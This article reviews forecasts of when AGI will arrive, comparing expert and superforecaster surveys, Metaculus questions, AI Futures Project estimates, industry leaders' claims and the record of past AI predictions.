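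The institute also asked when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI will exist, because a forecast can be scored only if somebody decides the outcome. The panel might take years to agree, which would make the date later than AGI's arrival.

An earlier question had a worse version of this problem, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance of happening, and that 90% of the panel would report it if it happened and 10% would report it even if it didn't. The average share she should expect is 30%, which is higher than her 25% probability, although the most likely share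 is 10%. The institute corrected its wording but said its main findings were unaffected. The AGI question is less prone to this error because it asks for the probability of a majority.

### How short-term forecasts have fared

On one short-term question, a model nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast within weeks. In the spring of 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The institute asked how long this time horizon would be by the end of the year, and the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

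The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. That was the average pace from 2019 to 2025, but recent estimates are closer to four months, and doubling at that pace would have given a horizon of about 6.4 hours by December. The experts seem to have trusted the long-run trend over the recent one. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, but starting from the May figure, a model would reach eight hours by early 2027 even if the horizon doubled only every seven months.

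A different group of forecasters underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and asked whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and specialists in the field 8.6%, according to the institute's posts (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on the question was 0.95, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving it a 50% chance.

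One surprise proves little, since about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen. But forecasters' misses on AI tests have mostly been in the same direction. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters' views have shifted, though not dramatically. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Superforecasters' answers in 2026 imply a chance of slightly more than 40% by the same year, though the question and many of the people were different. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, the panel's experts raised their ratings by only 0.2 points in nine months, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.4.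 Both groups still think AI's impact will most likely be comparable to that of electricity.

### The dates side by side

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and revise forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single "weakly general" system that can pass tests in conversation, language, school mathematics and an old video game. The harder one requires a system that can pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and can also pass exams, write programs and assemble a model car using a robot.

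The forecast date for the harder question moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field that language models largely drafted. The report also says that forecasts on both questions went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. In late July 2026, Metaculus's own list showed August 2028 and October 2032 for the two questions.

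Individuals give an even wider range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland lead the forecasting at the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Andrej Karpathy co-founded OpenAI. For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers by what year there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. The 18 who answered gave an average of 2099, with Brooks giving the latest date.

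| Forecaster | When | What the date refers to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in all mainly non-physical jobs | About 2057 (2050 if it comes this century) |
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | Passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | Passes harder tests, including a robot task | October 2032 |
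| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI that can replace an AI company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Cybernews poll of 103 researchers | October 2026 | Matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Middle answer: in 3 to 5 years |
| Hassabis | 2026 | All human cognitive abilities, including the highest creativity | 2028 or 2029; less than a year earlier, 5 to 10 years away |
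| Karpathy | October 2025 | Any economically valuable task | About a decade away |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer |
| Marcus | 2022 and 2026 | AGI, with five practical tests in 2022 | Offered to bet against it by 2029; says GPT-6 Astra is not AGI |
| Brooks | 2018 | Human-level AI | 2200 |

The sceptics disagree with each other as much as with the enthusiasts. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route, yet his central date is close to Karpathy's and well before the panel's. Brooks's date is more than a century later than any other in the table. His 50% chance by 2200 still implies about an 11% chance by 2050 on the simple curve used earlier for the AI Impacts surveys, though he might reject that curve.

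The poll's median answer is based on the assumption that everyone who didn't choose one of the three earliest options expected a later date, although some may have had no opinion. Playtech reports that only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, a milestone that comes before AGI. A system qualifies if the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group uses "AGI" only for a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

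In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes mainly because models had been completing longer software tasks than the two forecasters had expected.

In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again and introduced another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the present speed-up, U is the speed-up at which AI could replace the programmers, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the number of months left is

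d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The ratio is 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought its method had made the figure too low. With u = 1.2 the date moves to 2029, and if the doubling time is also ten months, to early 2032. Kokotajlo relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following April. Such impressions can be badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that in a METR trial with early 2025 tools, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed they had been 20% faster.

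The group was encouraged that this method, the time horizon and company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of the automated coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

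The group also compares events with *AI 2027* and estimates that progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Many people took the title as the authors' prediction. In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a similar milestone was 2030.

Old revisions to these forecasts still circulate as news. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date from 2027 to 2034 the previous January. Sarma and colleagues put the new date at about 2030. The two accounts may refer to different milestones, since the group also forecasts superintelligence, which would come after AGI. Kokotajlo had twice moved his dates earlier by the time Voss's article appeared. Since August the group has made clear that its dates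 assume AI companies go as fast as technically possible. A long pause in training, such as the one OpenAI began in September 2026, could therefore delay AGI without proving the forecasts wrong.

### Too early for decades, then too late

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That prediction had proved wrong by 1985. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

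In a study first published in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that people tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the prediction, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

The second finding was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala, who had misread a column about something else, agreed with her. Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding ten years later without the correction.

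The first finding is sounder, but the 95 predictions are not a fair sample of opinion, because people who did not expect AGI for a century had less reason to publish a date. Forecasters can also keep predicting AGI in twenty years without reasoning badly. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. Her median forecast is then twenty years away, and it will still be twenty years away if ten years pass without AGI or any useful news.

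The predicted wait for human-level AI has recently shrunk instead of staying constant. AI Impacts' respondents shortened their estimate from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024, and Metaculus users shortened theirs much more. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and found that every group had brought its dates closer, but that none was especially reliable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same product launches.

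The two kinds of error also concern different achievements. Simon predicted too early a date for machines doing all human work, whereas the superforecasters predicted too late a date for success in a mathematics contest. Experts could keep underestimating test scores and still be right about when AGI will arrive, or even expect it too early, if tests leave out the hardest parts of jobs. The record is therefore a good reason to predict earlier dates for benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to do so for AGI.

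### Who benefits from an early date?

In 2025 the heads of AI companies gave much earlier dates than the panel did. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei as expecting AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thought AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump's presidency ends in January 2029. Elon Musk said AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025.

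Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps these companies raise money and recruit staff. An AFP report by Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, found that many researchers regarded the claims as marketing. Sarma and colleagues think the companies' enormous spending is some evidence that they believe what they say. But they also find this reasoning circular, because the firms that forecast AGI soonest are often those investing the most. A company might also spend heavily on a small chance of AGI to keep a rival from getting there first.

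Their record so far is poor. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including Musk's and Amodei's. The website picks the most publicised claims, so its sample over-represents failures. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic put its own share at more than 80% in May 2026, so he may have been wrong by only a year or so, at least about his own company.

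Professional sceptics have interests too. Marcus has a public reputation as a critic of deep learning, LeCun has founded a company to build the world models he recommends, and Brooks sells robots that compete with humanoids. Sceptics also run less risk of embarrassment. Musk's 2025 deadline passed within about a year, but people alive today are unlikely to see Brooks's date of 2200 proved wrong unless AGI comes early.

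Changes in a person's forecast may be more informative than the forecast itself, because a person's interest in giving a particular answer usually changes more slowly. Hassabis had the same reasons to promise AGI soon when he predicted it in five to ten years as when he predicted it in 2028 or 2029. His revision is some evidence that he saw faster progress inside Google DeepMind, though competition for investors and staff may also have increased.

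### Definitions or facts?

Some forecasts are too vague for any event to settle. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the report doesn't define AGI. The omission matters because the report scores its own predictions every year, and it counted only two of the previous ten as fully right. The Cybernews poll has a similar problem even with a definition. In that poll, 22% of researchers say AGI exists and most say it doesn't. They are judging the same systems, so much of their disagreement must be about what counts as AGI.

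The AI Impacts surveys show that definitions affect forecasts most when they include physical work or every occupation. Definitions explain much less of the disagreement about purely cognitive AGI. The AI Futures Project requires a system as good as the top experts, whereas the panel's main definition requires one better than the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project thus requires more ability, yet it expects AGI decades earlier. The panel's cost limit and majority requirement could explain a few years of the gap, and so could the AI Futures Project's assumption that nothing slows development.

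The panel provides more direct evidence, because all its members answer the same questions. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. When they asked in 2025 whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Different readings of "substantially help" can hardly explain all of that gap.

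Much of the disagreement over cognitive AGI probably comes from two factual questions, whether current methods are enough and how much AI will speed up its own development. In the Cybernews poll, 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be, while nearly all the others thought AGI needed a breakthrough. On the second question, 26% said AI could already improve itself with little human help, while 35% expected this to take between three and 25 years. Kokotajlo's early dates depend on a large speed-up in programming that carries over to the rest of AI research. If it doesn't carry over, he could be right about the automated coder in 2028 and still be decades too early about AGI.
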